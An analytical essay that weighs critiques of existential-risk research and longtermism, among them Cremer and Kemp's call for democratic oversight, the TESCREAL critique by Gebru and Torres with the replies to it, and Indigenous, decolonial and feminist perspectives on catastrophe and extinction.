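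Landemore's separate argument about voting relies on averaging. If a jar holds 12 marbles and three people guess 6, 10 and 14, their average guess of 10 is off by 2, while their individual guesses are off by an average of 3⅓. The average guess is closer because the high and low guesses partly cancel out. Landemore accepts that voting amplifies mistakes when people share a bias, but thinks the problem is unlikely to be severe in a free society with reasonably informed voters. Shared bias could be harder to avoid with disasters that nobody has ever experienced.

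The most serious problem for Cremer and Kemp is that the theorem assumes all solvers use the same value function V, while they want democracy largely because people disagree about which futures are good. At most, the theorem could support diversity on factual questions, such as how a food shortage might spread. A field run mostly by philosophers may well miss things that an epidemiologist or an engineer would notice, which is a good reason to recruit more widely. But this does not show that randomly chosen citizens would improve the field's estimates. The case for letting citizens decide is stronger when it rests on fairness and protection against extreme measures.

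### Surveys, assemblies and a division of labor

Cremer and Kemp recommend separating the science of catastrophe from the ethics. Scientists would study what causes global catastrophes and human extinction, and how likely they are. Whether and why extinction is bad, and which kinds of society are good, would be separate questions. A volcanologist can estimate how a huge eruption would affect harvests without deciding what we owe to people who may never be born. The separation would also prevent some confusion, because journalists often report Ord's one-in-six estimate as the chance of extinction when it also covers permanent collapse and dystopia. Cremer and Kemp accept that the separation can't be complete, since deciding whether a remedy is worth its dangers requires value judgments.

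They also want more surveys of what people hope for and fear from the far future. Experts could still reject the public's intuitions but would need strong arguments to do so. Policy recommendations would go to deliberative assemblies and then to a wider group of citizens for approval.

Cremer and Kemp cite citizens' assemblies on climate change as precedents. In these assemblies, a randomly selected, representative group of citizens hears from experts, deliberates and makes recommendations. According to Cremer and Kemp, climate assemblies have called for policy changes in many sectors and for laws against ecocide, the large-scale destruction of nature. This suggests that ordinary people can deal with a complicated global problem and do not always prefer cheap or easy measures. Advanced AI would be harder for an assembly, because experts disagree more about the basic facts, and whoever picked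 the speakers could influence the result. A national assembly would also represent only one country.

On the forum, one commenter predicted that a global citizens' assembly would cut spending on the risks from AI, engineered viruses and nuclear war. Another replied that this assumes the current spending is right. If the arguments for it are as strong as the field believes, they should persuade randomly chosen people who have time to examine them. The 70% support in the YouGov poll makes that somewhat more plausible, though respondents give up nothing by agreeing that something should be a priority.

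### Objections on publication

Cremer and Kemp said that some people had pressed them not to publish. After publication, several commenters who disagreed with parts of the paper welcomed the debate, while others thought it was badly argued. One commenter, Rubi, complained that the paper covered too much and often cited a source where it should have made an argument, as in its claim that it was "unclear" why controlling the order in which technologies arrive would work better than banning some of them.

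Cremer and Kemp replied that the paper had to be broad because it criticized a whole approach. They said it was more like a research agenda and took clear positions only on some points, such as the need for diversity and for democratic judgment of policies. Rubi answered that pointing out unanswered questions is a way of arguing against a view, and that authors who do it should check whether somebody has already answered them. Rubi's point is fair. A research agenda can leave questions open, but it should include the best available answers so that readers can tell which questions are still open.

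Rubi also objected that the paper ignored future generations, who cannot vote. Cremer's reply did not address this. The objection matters most when living people would benefit from something that harms their descendants, because then even a fair vote would leave out those with the most to lose. The conflict is smaller with extinction, since the people alive at the time would die too. As Shulman and Thornley showed, concern for present citizens already justifies a good deal of spending on prevention. Longtermist philosophers have no better claim to a mandate, because future people did not choose them either. But the philosophers can speak for the interests that future people probably have, such as being alive and free, and they could do so in front of an assembly.

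Another commenter noted that majorities have often been badly wrong about morality. Most people once held terrible views about women, animals and people of other races, and reformers like Benjamin Lay and Jeremy Bentham were right to oppose those views. Someone replied that Bentham was arguing against his own privileges, whereas a philosophy that appeals to billionaires deserves more suspicion. The stronger reply is that Cremer and Kemp object to a minority imposing risks on everyone else before persuading them, not to a minority voicing its views.

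The same commenter asked whether the paper's logic meant replacing the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate science, with a citizens' assembly, and whether donors would have to give all their money to governments. Cremer answered no to both, because countries that hold climate assemblies still rely on the panel's scientists, and institutions other than governments can also make decisions democratically. A commenter who had defended the paper still thought collective control of funding would make it impossible to back risky ideas or neglected causes. Cremer and Kemp's proposal is more convincing for policies that would bind everyone than for individual research grants.

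Cremer wanted to start a critical discussion within effective altruism. Torres, who had worked with Kemp on an early draft, wanted to warn outsiders against the movement. They stopped working together before Cremer and Kemp wrote the published version.

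## The TESCREAL critique and whether the label fits

Torres went on to write that warning with Timnit Gebru. Gebru had met effective altruists who thought the most important work in AI was saving humanity from superintelligence, and this irritated her. She wanted to write about how eugenics, the project of breeding "better" people, had influenced the attempt to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). In Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the transcript of a 2023 public conversation, the two recall that they could hardly mention Bostrom in their draft without listing his ties to one movement after another, and that other people needed similar lists. The acronym was meant to save space. Their paper came out in April 2024 in *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power*, a special issue of the online journal First Monday.

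Cremer and Kemp had criticized an ideal type, which no actual person has to match. Gebru and Torres describe a real movement with founders, funders and a history, so evidence about those people can support or weaken their critique. They make a historical claim (the movement descends from eugenics), a sociological one (its parts belong together), a moral one (its ideals are discriminatory and dangerous) and a causal one (it drives the race to build AGI). Any of these could be true while the others are false.

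The movements emerged in roughly the order of the letters in TESCREAL, according to Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, a website based on the paper.

| Letters | Movement | Central idea | Beginnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | Transhumanism | Technology should take people beyond their biological limits | Word popularized in 1957, organized movement from the late 1980s |
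| E | Extropianism | Intelligence and order can grow without limit, helped by free markets | Extropy Institute, 1988 |
| S | Singularitarianism | Self-improving AI will soon transform the world | Word coined in 1991 |
| C | Cosmism | Posthuman minds should spread through the universe and redesign it | Ben Goertzel's *A Cosmist Manifesto*, 2010 |
| R | Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason better | Yudkowsky's website LessWrong, 2009 |
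| EA | Effective altruism | Evidence and calculation show how to do the most good | Centre for Effective Altruism, 2011 |
| L | Longtermism | Improving the far future is a key moral priority | Word coined in 2017 |

Torres treats extropianism, singularitarianism and cosmism as varieties of transhumanism, so the first four letters naturally go together. It is harder to say whether they belong with rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. At the Truthdig event, Gebru said that these three don't have to be transhumanist, although longtermists seemed very much like transhumanists to her. She saw a habit of maximizing some quantity in all seven. Torres agreed that utilitarianism had been hugely influential, but said people can be transhumanists, effective altruists or longtermists without being utilitarians.

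### Descent from eugenics

The genealogy begins with Francis Galton, who argued in 1869 that ability is inherited and that well-chosen marriages could produce a highly gifted race within several generations. He coined the word "eugenics" in 1883. His followers wanted people with traits they admired to have more children, and people they considered unfit to have fewer or none. California forcibly sterilized people from 1909 to 1979, and Nazi Germany used the state's program as a template.

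The biologist Julian Huxley connects this history to transhumanism. In 1957 he used the word for the idea that humanity could "transcend itself" as a species, partly by controlling heredity, and two years later he became president of the British Eugenics Society. Torres thinks it was a short step from eugenics to transhumanism, because people who believed selective breeding could produce the best possible humans could go on to try to create something better than humans. Modern transhumanists hope to do so with genetic engineering, brain implants or AI, within a single generation and by individual choice. Gebru and Torres call this a second wave of eugenics. In a summary with the same title as the paper, *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal (2025) notes that people in this second wave deny any connection to the prejudices of the first, and that Gebru and Torres doubt them.

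Huxley's part in this history is well documented. In *Eugenics and the Modern Synthesis, Part II*, Riskin (2026) presents him as the person who best embodies the meeting of genetics, eugenics and the "modern synthesis", which joined Darwin's theory to genetics and became the basis of today's evolutionary biology. Evolutionary biology therefore shares an ancestor with transhumanism, and that is no reason to reject it, so the genealogy can't settle whether transhumanists are right. A eugenic past is a good reason to check a proposal for old prejudices, but it doesn't show that the proposal contains them.

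The check may well give different results for different proposals. Parents who choose an embryo without a painful disease are not doing what California did, even if the word "eugenics" covers both. Torres expects voluntary enhancement programs to restrict freedom in practice. That could happen, for instance if employers came to expect enhanced workers, but the argument for it would have to rest on how labor markets work, not on Huxley's presidency of a eugenics society in 1959.

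The descent is also less direct for the movements behind the acronym's last letters than for those behind its first. Torres describes effective altruism as what happens when rationalists turn from rationality to morality, and rationalism as a product of transhumanism. But the Centre for Effective Altruism formed in Oxford around MacAskill and Ord, and its first concern was global poverty. In *What is TESCREALism?*, Morris calls the paper invaluable but finds the link between eugenics and AI as tools for human improvement "underexplored, and maybe strained", because people everywhere seem to imagine progress.

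*Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies the same method to the critics. It traces their talk of millenarianism (the expectation of a coming perfect age) to Christian and ideological debates of the early and mid-twentieth century. The post may be right about that origin, but whether people in Silicon Valley really have millenarian hopes is a separate question, which can be answered by reading what they have written.

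### One movement or several

The evidence that the seven ideologies belong together is mostly biographical. Bostrom wrote to the Extropians' mailing list in the 1990s, co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 and wrote some of longtermism's founding papers. His Oxford institute shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism for years. Yudkowsky was an early Extropian before he founded LessWrong. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in the AI company DeepMind, co-founded both the Cambridge center and the Future of Life Institute.

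There is a real overlap among the leaders. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023), which examines the quarrel between researchers who study AI's existing harms and those who want to keep future systems under control, describes the bundle more mildly as "distinct but overlapping communities". The leaders' biographies don't show what ordinary members believe, and a list of connections can make a network look tighter than it is. For example, Globaia lists an Open Philanthropy grant under xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, but by the site's own account the money went to the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit whose director advises xAI.

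James Hughes, who runs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and Eli Sennesh, a postdoctoral researcher at Vanderbilt, reject the label altogether. In their essay *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*, they say critics treat a set of complicated philosophies as one reactionary bundle promoted by a Silicon Valley cabal. They compare this to older conspiracy theories and call for a left-wing futurism that would correct the philosophies' flaws. In July 2025, they were still arguing against the acronym on Bungacast's podcast *Are we living in fast times*.

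The charge of "conspiracy theory" is too strong, because Gebru and Torres rely largely on manifestos, public statements and news reports about investments, and their argument doesn't require anyone to have plotted in secret. Hughes's own politics are a better objection to the label than his accusation is. He has long defended a democratic, left-wing transhumanism, which has little in common with the Extropians' faith in free markets. If even the first two movements in the acronym can differ this much, membership in one is weak evidence about someone's views on the others.

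Brennan accepts more of the critique. Yudkowsky and the investor Marc Andreessen disagree about almost everything in AI policy, but Brennan thinks their argument depends on shared assumptions. Both believe that human minds are not special, that the future will soon become very strange, that AI will do much to shape it and that humanity's descendants should spread to the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look alike to a medieval peasant because both want elections, free speech and equal laws. An outsider who knows nothing of transhumanism may find the Silicon Valley debate baffling, and the concept of TESCREALism helps make sense of it.

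Brennan objects that Torres confuses the assumptions behind a debate with the beliefs of everyone in it. An effective altruist can accept the case for worrying about advanced AI while rejecting transhumanism and extropianism. Many people who build AI have never heard of any of the seven movements.

Torres answers that not everyone who falls under one of the letters is a "TESCREAList". In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres defines the word as someone who endorses most or all of the bundle. The paper likewise says that not everyone who wants to build AGI holds these views. But later in the same Truthdig article, Torres also defines a TESCREAList as "anyone who’s linked to more than one of these ideologies".

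These definitions pick out very different groups. A woman who gives a tenth of her salary to malaria charities, enjoys rationalist meetups and thinks settling space is a waste of money is a TESCREAList by the second definition but not by the first. The first is stricter, so the label reveals more about what a person believes, but it may fit few people beyond the well-known figures, while the second covers many more people and reveals little about their beliefs. Critics can use either definition, but they can't count members by the second and then blame all of them for beliefs that only the first requires.

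Torres's account of longtermism has a similar problem. Torres supports caring about future generations but says that longtermism, even in its moderate form, involves a duty to colonize space and create as many people as possible. Some longtermists do believe in this duty, but the usual definition of longtermism is broad enough to include Cremer and Kemp. It would also include someone who wants a small, stable population to live well on Earth for a million years. Torres's objections apply to the expansionist version, which Bostrom's numbers support.

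In *More Everything Forever* (2025), the science journalist Adam Becker, who trained as an astrophysicist, challenges the shared assumptions directly. He argues that the technology billionaires' plans for space settlement, immortality and superintelligence rest on poor science and help to justify their power. This criticism doesn't depend on anyone's intellectual ancestry or on who counts as a member. It does need a separate argument for each technology, because Mars could prove uninhabitable even if machines become more intelligent than humans.

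### Prejudice, utopia and the replacement of humanity

One part of Gebru and Torres's moral claim is that the prejudices of the old eugenicists are pervasive in the movement. They cite an email to the Extropian list in which Bostrom said that Black people are less intelligent than white people. Torres found the email decades later. Bostrom apologized for using a racial slur but, according to Torres, did not withdraw the claim about intelligence. Gebru and Torres also cite the movement's preoccupation with IQ and prominent longtermists who refer approvingly to Charles Murray, who co-wrote *The Bell Curve*.

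Torres also cites a passage from Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks, which considers the possibility that less intellectually gifted people will have more children until humanity becomes "less brainy but more fertile". Eugenicists expressed the same worry in almost the same words. However, Bostrom goes on to say that IQ scores have been rising and that natural selection is too slow to matter before other developments overtake it. He evidently took the question seriously, but the passage doesn't show that the whole project depends on the answer.

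The most troubling item is Cremer's report that the Centre for Effective Altruism had tested a system for scoring members of its community. She reported that members would lose points for an IQ below 120, and could also gain points for working on AGI safety or lose them for working on poverty or climate change. This matters more than an old email because an institution was considering how to rank people. Still, a trial of one scoring system can't establish that prejudice is "pervasive". That would require knowing how common such attitudes are among effective altruists or rationalists, and whether they are more common than among, say, other graduates of the same universities.

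*Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper on anti-Blackness and AI safety, builds on this part of the critique. Drawing on the theorist Sylvia Wynter, it argues that the movement speaks of liberating all humanity, but its idea of the human excludes Black and other marginalized people. If so, the prejudice could persist even if no member were openly racist, because plans for the future would already be based on assumptions about whose abilities are worth enhancing. The paper also says that most proponents of the bundle share a fantasy of creating superintelligence, but biographies of the leaders can't show what most proponents believe.

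The other part of the moral claim is that longtermism combines a vision of paradise with the belief that good ends justify harsh means. Torres, a former longtermist, left the movement partly after reading about utopian movements that turned violent, many of which had shared this combination. Torres worries that if the future contains almost infinite value, almost any sacrifice for it could seem justified. Torres cites Yudkowsky, who was asked how many people may die to prevent AGI. He replied that enough should survive to repopulate the world, since then "there’s still a chance of reaching the stars someday".

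Brennan points out that Yudkowsky was defending a hypothetical treaty that would permit strikes on countries that build dangerous AI, even nuclear powers. Governments have weighed the risk of nuclear war against other dangers since 1945, and NATO did so when it armed Ukraine. Torres also wants a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, and Brennan asks how anyone could enforce it without some threat of force. These points fairly answer the charge that only TESCREALists would take such a risk, but they don't address the worry about Yudkowsky's reply, in which he would tolerate the deaths of nearly everyone alive.

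Torres also objects to the movement's thought experiments. In the best known, Yudkowsky argues that it is better for one person to be tortured for fifty years than for an unimaginably large number of people to get a speck in the eye. Brennan replies that moral philosophers routinely invent repugnant cases to find where our principles and intuitions conflict. But philosophers mostly ignore the results outside the classroom, while rationalists and effective altruists act on some of them. Brennan admits that the danger comes from acting on them.

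Their protection is a habit they call "getting off the crazy train", which means declining to follow an argument once its conclusion becomes monstrous. Someone might accept that future people matter and still refuse to kill anybody for a one-in-a-billion reduction in extinction risk, because they think a mistake in the reasoning is far more likely than a justified killing. Brennan concedes that nobody has a principled account of when to stop. The habit probably keeps most people from doing anything terrible, but it depends on personal judgment, and a person with great power and poor judgment could follow an argument too far. Brennan notes that effective altruists universally condemned the fraud of Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur who gave to their causes. However, they condemned it after it came to light, which was too late to prevent it.

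In 2025 and 2026 Torres made a further charge of "pro-extinctionism", Torres's term for the view that it would be good, or at least no great loss, if digital or other posthuman beings replaced our species. Bostrom's original definition of existential risk refers to "Earth-originating intelligent life" rather than to human beings, so someone could campaign against existential risk and still accept a future without humans.

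Torres is right that the word "extinction" hides this difference, and the difference would surprise many people who support preventing extinction. But the new term also groups together views that should be treated separately. Letting people choose to become digital minds, over centuries, is quite different from letting machines displace us against our will. Yudkowsky, whom Torres counts among the leading TESCREALists, wants to stop AI research because he expects it to kill everyone.

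### Did these ideas start the race to build AGI?

The causal claim is the boldest of the four. Torres writes in the reference article *TESCREAL* that the AGI race "emerged to fulfill the cosmic mission of realizing utopia". Good evidence supports part of this. Goertzel, the cosmist, co-edited the first book on AGI in 2007 and wanted to build "transhuman AGI". Shane Legg, who had suggested the term "AGI", co-founded DeepMind in 2010. His co-founder Demis Hassabis sought out Peter Thiel, who became one of the company's first investors, after the Singularity Summit, a conference for people who expected a leap in machine intelligence.

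Google bought DeepMind in 2014. That year Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* warned that doom was the "default outcome" of a badly designed AGI, but it also held that a well-designed one was worth building. The book influenced Musk, who helped found OpenAI in 2015, and former OpenAI executives founded Anthropic in 2021. Gebru remembers when most AI researchers laughed at talk of superintelligence. Those who took it seriously often came from these movements, and they founded companies. Without them, the race to build AGI would probably have started later or with different participants.

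It is much less clear that the ideas explain why anyone first wanted such machines. The 1955 proposal that launched the field of AI already aimed at machines capable of the most advanced human thought, two years before Huxley's essay on transhumanism. The ideas also do not explain why the race continues. Torres grants that Microsoft and Google want profit and says only that the ideology is "no less integral". After ChatGPT gained 100 million users in two months, even a company with no interest in posthumans had good reason to compete. One could test the two explanations by checking whether the founders and investors of companies that joined the race after 2022 had any connection to the bundle.

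Torres also overstates how much the philosophy favors speed. As Torres describes it, the philosophy holds that utopia needs AGI, so humanity must build it as fast as possible while keeping it under control. But Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* puts safety far ahead of speed. A person can want AI companies to slow down because they want the posthuman future.

One argument in the paper doesn't depend on the eugenics genealogy. Engineers normally test a product against the job it is supposed to do, but AGI is supposed to do every job, and its builders don't agree on a definition. Jaiswal explains that Gebru and Torres therefore consider such "unscoped" systems inherently unsafe and would prefer well-defined ones. Meta's Galactica is a small example. Meta advertised the model for summarizing papers, solving math problems and more, but withdrew the public demo after three days because users had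 got it to produce authoritative-sounding nonsense. Testers can still check a general system for particular dangers, such as whether it helps people to make a pathogen, but they can't foresee all its uses. Even someone who accepts the genealogy would need this argument to show that AGI is unsafe.

### Accelerationists and advocates of a pause

The people grouped under the TESCREAL label disagree about whether to build AGI now, which weakens the case that the label describes one movement. In 2023, Yudkowsky called for an indefinite halt, the Future of Life Institute asked for a pause of at least six months on systems more powerful than GPT-4, and Andreessen called developing AI a moral obligation. The effective accelerationism movement sides with Andreessen and holds that any slowdown will cause deaths.

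Torres regards these as disputes within one movement. Torres describes the futures that effective accelerationists and effective altruists want as "more or less identical" on *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page published by Gebru's research institute, DAIR. The two camps differ mainly over how likely AGI is to kill everyone. Andreessen put "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile. Gebru also points to Musk, who signed the letter asking for a pause and founded xAI about three months later. She thinks he has been consistent, because he warns of an apocalypse whenever somebody else controls the leading company.

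This may be a good explanation of Musk, but it doesn't work for Yudkowsky, who has no AI company to protect. Disagreement over the probability of doom also matters because it determines whether someone wants to build a technology or ban it. Torres, who supports a moratorium, is much closer to Yudkowsky on that question than Andreessen is. The label helps describe what sort of distant future these people would like, but it is nearly useless for predicting how they would vote on a bill to stop large training runs.

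Brennan gives two accounts of what Torres and the longtermists disagree about. Early on, Brennan says they disagree about facts: people who expect AI to kill us within 30 years worry about AI, while those who don't expect this worry more about the climate. By the end, Brennan says the dispute is "entirely and exclusively about what the utopia ought to look like". The two accounts can't both be complete. The first better explains why people choose different causes, and the second explains why Torres objects even to a future in which AI turns out to be safe.

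People outside the bundle also test whether the label fits. At the Truthdig event, Torres recalled that longtermists had once struggled to interest Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, in the dangers of superintelligence. Both men later became prominent in warning of those dangers. Gebru agreed that neither had belonged to the bundle and suggested that they got the idea from people who did. Bengio had talked with Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, and Hinton's former student Ilya Sutskever had co-founded OpenAI.

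That may be how they first came to take the idea seriously, but people also change their minds because someone shows them a good argument. ÓhÉigeartaigh also reports a large survey of AI researchers, and few people would call every respondent who took the danger seriously a TESCREAList. Worry about extinction is therefore weak evidence that someone holds the founding philosophy, wherever the worry started.

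### What a decisive survey would ask

Surveys can't show whether the TESCREAL bundle exists if they measure only how worried people are, or if they cover only one organization's members, such as those of the World Transhumanist Association. A better survey would randomly sample AI company staff, AI-safety researchers, effective altruists and LessWrong readers, and compare them with AI researchers outside these communities.

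It would ask about each belief separately, in plain words and without naming any movement. Should people be free to extend their lives indefinitely? Is it a loss if happy people never come to exist? Would a peaceful world that never builds AGI be a catastrophe? Would it be acceptable for machines to replace humanity, and does it matter whether people consent? May a government let a million people die to reduce the risk of extinction by a tiny amount? Further questions would cover race, disability and who should have children, and comparing the answers with the comparison group's would test the charge of prejudice.

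The pattern of answers would matter more than any single percentage. If Gebru and Torres are right, people who favor life extension should also be likely to favor settling space, creating vast numbers of people and sacrificing present lives for them, and the link should be strong well beyond the best-known figures. If Brennan is right, respondents should share a few expectations about technology but disagree widely on the moral questions. It would also help to ask AI company staff why they took their jobs, and whether they would still want to build AGI if it could never lead to immortality or space settlement. Their answers could not establish why the companies were founded, since people remember their motives selectively. Letters and pitches to investors from the founding years would be better evidence of that.

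## Indigenous, decolonial, feminist and ecological critiques

Many Indigenous writers start from a catastrophe in the past rather than the future ones that AI researchers and effective altruists fear. Feminist critics ask who is cast as the savior in stories about the end of the world. Literary and philosophical critics object to treating intelligence as the thing most worth saving, and ecological critics object to what this means for other species. These criticisms often appear together, sometimes in the same book, but they rest on different values, so one can accept some and reject others.

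### Life after the end of a world

The Potawatomi philosopher Kyle Whyte (2018), in *Indigenous science (fiction) for the Anthropocene*, argues that stories about a coming climate apocalypse leave out the people who have been through one. Colonialism has already inflicted on Indigenous peoples the ecosystem collapse, species loss, economic ruin, forced relocation and cultural breakup that others dread.

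The Americas after 1492 are the clearest case. Heather Davis and Zoe Todd, whom Whyte quotes, put the loss at 50 million Indigenous people. If that was 90% of the population, the share ÓhÉigeartaigh cites for the epidemics, then about 55 million people had lived there and five or six million were left. Some estimates of the share are as high as 95%, and all these figures are uncertain because nobody took a census before the Europeans came. The world then had roughly half a billion people, so about a tenth of humanity died. Many researchers use that threshold for a global catastrophe, although these deaths took more than a century and happened in one hemisphere.

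Whyte also describes losses that a death toll does not include. In the nineteenth century, the United States forced many Potawatomi to move from the Great Lakes to Kansas and Oklahoma, where they had to learn to live in a different climate without many of the plants and animals they knew. Whyte compares losing access to a species in this way to its extinction. The species may still thrive elsewhere, but the people who depended on it no longer have it. The Potawatomi botanist Robin Kimmerer sees today's warming as the second time her people have had to adapt to a new climate.

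The Anishinaabe peoples, who include the Potawatomi, used to change their political institutions with the seasons, and women often led them. Whyte thinks their ancestors would have seen the present as a dystopia, in which their descendants live with "dramatically curtailed collective agency". This is close to Bostrom's definition of an existential risk, which includes anything that would "permanently and drastically curtail" the potential of intelligent life. The main difference is that Bostrom counts the potential of humanity as a whole. Humanity keeps that potential when one people loses its land and self-government, and by Bostrom's standard may even gain more if the colonizers build a more technologically advanced society there. Whyte would also reject the word "permanently", since many Indigenous people are working to restore what colonialism took from them.

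The Brazilian philosopher Déborah Danowski and the anthropologist Eduardo Viveiros de Castro question whether there is only one world to lose. They see a world as a relationship between living beings and their surroundings. In *Is There Any World to Come?* (2015), they describe two ways this relationship can end. In a "world without us", humans die out and the rest of nature goes on, while in an "us without world", people survive but lose everything that made the world theirs. As Peterson's review *Humans and Terrans at the Ends of the World* (2018) explains, Danowski and Viveiros de Castro think believers in a technological Singularity look forward to the second ending, since those believers hope to leave biology and the Earth behind. Conquest forced a similar loss on the Amazonian peoples.

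This idea draws on Amazonian myths that reverse the usual Western story of evolution. In many of them, people came first, and some of them later turned into animals, plants, rivers and stars. On this view, animal species are peoples with their own societies, and a hunter has to deal with them almost as a diplomat deals with foreign nations. A world can therefore end for jaguars as well as for humans. Peterson reports that Danowski and Viveiros de Castro describe the end of the world as a "fractal" event, meaning that it happens at many scales.

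Defenders of existential-risk studies can reply that the colonized peoples of the Americas had survivors. Verso's *Eduardo Viveiros de Castro* puts the number of Indigenous people alive today at perhaps 300 million or more, most of them survivors of colonialism. Human extinction would end every culture and project, including those that Indigenous peoples are working to restore, and leave nobody to rebuild a language or reclaim land.

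Whyte's own ethics supports this reply. The Anishinaabe word *aanikoobijigan* means both "ancestor" and "descendant", and Whyte describes a practice of asking how past and future generations would judge what we do now. It includes asking how to become a good ancestor, which is impossible without descendants. This resembles Ord's argument that extinction would betray the past.

The reply is limited, though, because some peoples left no survivors. Between 1783 and 1793, a Portuguese expedition drew two masked men of the Jurupixuna, an Amazonian people that no longer exists. Humanity's survival would have been little comfort to the last of them. Their case shows that the complete end of a people has already happened, perhaps many times, and that researchers can study how it happened.

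Danowski and Viveiros de Castro often stress that the end of Western capitalist civilization need not be the end of everybody. This may be true of a financial collapse, or even a war between rich countries, but it would not be true of a pathogen that reached every village on Earth. In *The Ends of the World* (2017), they accept that the environmental catastrophe they expect will "hit us all in one way or another", starting with the poorest. So they disagree with the field mainly about who caused the danger and whose way of life should survive it, and less about whether humanity shares it.

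### The charge of "white futures"

In *Worlding beyond ‘the’ ‘end’ of ‘the world’*, Mitchell and Chaudhury (2020) examine popular and academic writing on human extinction and global catastrophe, and ask whose world its writers expect to end. They conclude that the real task of this writing is "securing white futures", and that it is not driven by a general concern for the future. They contrast it with futures imagined by Black and Indigenous writers and other people of color, which they find more just. In *Extinction*, Theriault and Mitchell (2020) discuss a widely read magazine article about an "uninhabitable Earth", and similarly ask for whom it is uninhabitable and who made it so.

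One of Mitchell and Chaudhury's examples is a 2008 book chapter by the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson reasoned that if a disaster left only a hundred people alive, they could not run an industrial society and would probably have to begin again as hunter-gatherers. He suggested it might make sense to "stock a refuge with real hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers", who would have to be disciplined enough to wait inside until it was safe to leave. Mitchell and Chaudhury write that Hanson "quite literally" proposes to imprison and enslave people of color so that whiteness can regenerate.

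Hanson replied that he had meant to hire such people with their consent, as a hiker might hire a local guide. He also asked how repopulating the world with people of color was supposed to promote whiteness. He is right about the passage, which doesn't mention force. As a reader of his reply pointed out, the discipline he had in mind was plausibly self-discipline. The charge is weak if this passage is among the best evidence for it.

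A milder criticism of Hanson's chapter is sound. He presents foraging and farming as stages on the way back to industry, and he values foragers for skills that would get humanity through the first stage. He doesn't consider that they might want to go on living as foragers, or might have their own ideas about what a refuge is for. Someone can make this assumption without hostility to other peoples, so the criticism doesn't depend on evidence about motives. Mitchell and Chaudhury would have a stronger case if they claimed only that much writing about extinction takes a return to industrial society for granted.

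### Saviors and care

The media theorist Joanna Zylinska develops a feminist version of the argument in *The End of Man: A Feminist Counterapocalypse* (2018). She observes that stories about the end of humanity often come with a promise of rescue by technology, such as an upgraded human body or an escape to another planet. Both the "man" who faces his end and the hero who prevents it tend to be powerful Western men used to being in control. Zylinska's "counterapocalypse" does without the hero. Drawing on the anthropologist Anna Tsing, she treats precarity, or dependence on others and on things we don't control, as an ordinary part of life rather than a defect for engineers to remove.

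*The Existential Roots of Existential Risk* (2021), a chapter in Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods's book *Calamity Theory*, discusses an example of the attitude she has in mind. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu suggested that biomedical "moral enhancement" could make people, and men in particular, less dangerous. Schuster and Woods reply that a quick technical fix imposed from above is itself rather masculinist. Feminists have spent generations on the slower work of changing how men and women treat each other.

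In *Transhumanism and Existential Risk with Josh Schuster and Derek Woods*, an episode of the podcast The Good Robot, the two guests describe a lecture by a well-known researcher in the field. The lecturer thought that scientists should study how to make volcanoes erupt on command, since eruptions cool the atmosphere. He didn't mention asking the people who live beside the volcanoes, many of whom are Indigenous. Schuster and Woods think consent and cooperation make the world safer, and they were astonished that the field so seldom discusses either.

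An ethics of care would lead researchers to ask who does the work that keeps people alive in a disaster. In a pandemic, for example, a new vaccine saves few lives if nurses are too ill to give it, or if people don't trust them enough to take it. A plan that covers only the laboratory leaves out most of the people needed to carry it out. Schuster and Woods say that such care, together with technology, helped make recent catastrophes survivable.

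They acknowledge that care can do harm, quoting the philosopher María Puig de la Bellacasa's warning that it can exhaust the people who give it and control the people who receive it. They also admit that their philosophy won't stop a catastrophe by itself. Mutual support can't deflect an asteroid, and sometimes a few specialists may be the only people who can prevent a disaster. It would be foolish to refuse their help out of distaste for saviors. Ord mostly hopes for better institutions and a wiser civilization, so the criticism of saviors fits some technology billionaires better than him. Feminists have a stronger argument about what gets funded and who is consulted than about whether the dangers are real.

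### Intelligence, genocide and mortality

Schuster and Woods mainly criticize Bostrom's phrase "Earth-originating intelligent life". They draw on the critic Claire Colebrook, who argues that Bostrom wants to preserve intelligence rather than a species. In that case, the loss of intelligence would count as extinction, but the loss of a people who had less of it would be "merely" genocide. Powerful groups have long claimed superior intelligence to excuse violence and theft, and Colebrook thinks that measuring life by intelligence will always lead to ranking some lives below others.

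The last step doesn't follow. Someone can believe that intelligent life has special value without believing that more intelligent people have more of it, just as someone can support giving every adult a vote without supporting extra votes for intelligent adults. For a total utilitarian, the same amount of well-being counts equally in a genius and in a person with a severe learning disability. The criticism applies better to transhumanism. If the lives of enhanced posthumans would be far better than ours, as Bostrom expects, then a utilitarian with limited resources might prefer to create posthumans rather than more people like us, which would rank some lives above others, though still by well-being.

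Schuster and Woods want to recognize many kinds of intelligence, including emotional, ethical and ecological, and they ask why a superintelligence wouldn't be good at caring for a planet. This broadens what counts as intelligence, but worth would still depend on having some kind of it. Saying that people matter whether or not they are intelligent in any sense would better answer Colebrook's objection.

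Schuster and Woods's complaint about genocide is easier to defend. In 2002 Bostrom listed past disasters that included the two world wars and smallpox, one of the diseases that depopulated the Americas. He wrote that even the worst of them are "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life" from the perspective of humankind as a whole. Schuster and Woods find it offensive to treat genocides as blips on the way to a greater intelligence, and strange to judge how much real history matters by an imaginary future event.

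Bostrom could say that he was describing consequences. The wars and epidemics did not end the species, whereas extinction would destroy every people at once, so anyone who hates genocide has an especially strong reason to prevent it. That is a good answer to the charge of indifference, but "ripples" still suggests that these events were small, and they seem small only if one looks at the species and ignores everyone in it. Researchers could rank extinction as worse without using such language. They also have a practical reason to avoid it, since they will need help from people whose families lived through what Bostrom described.

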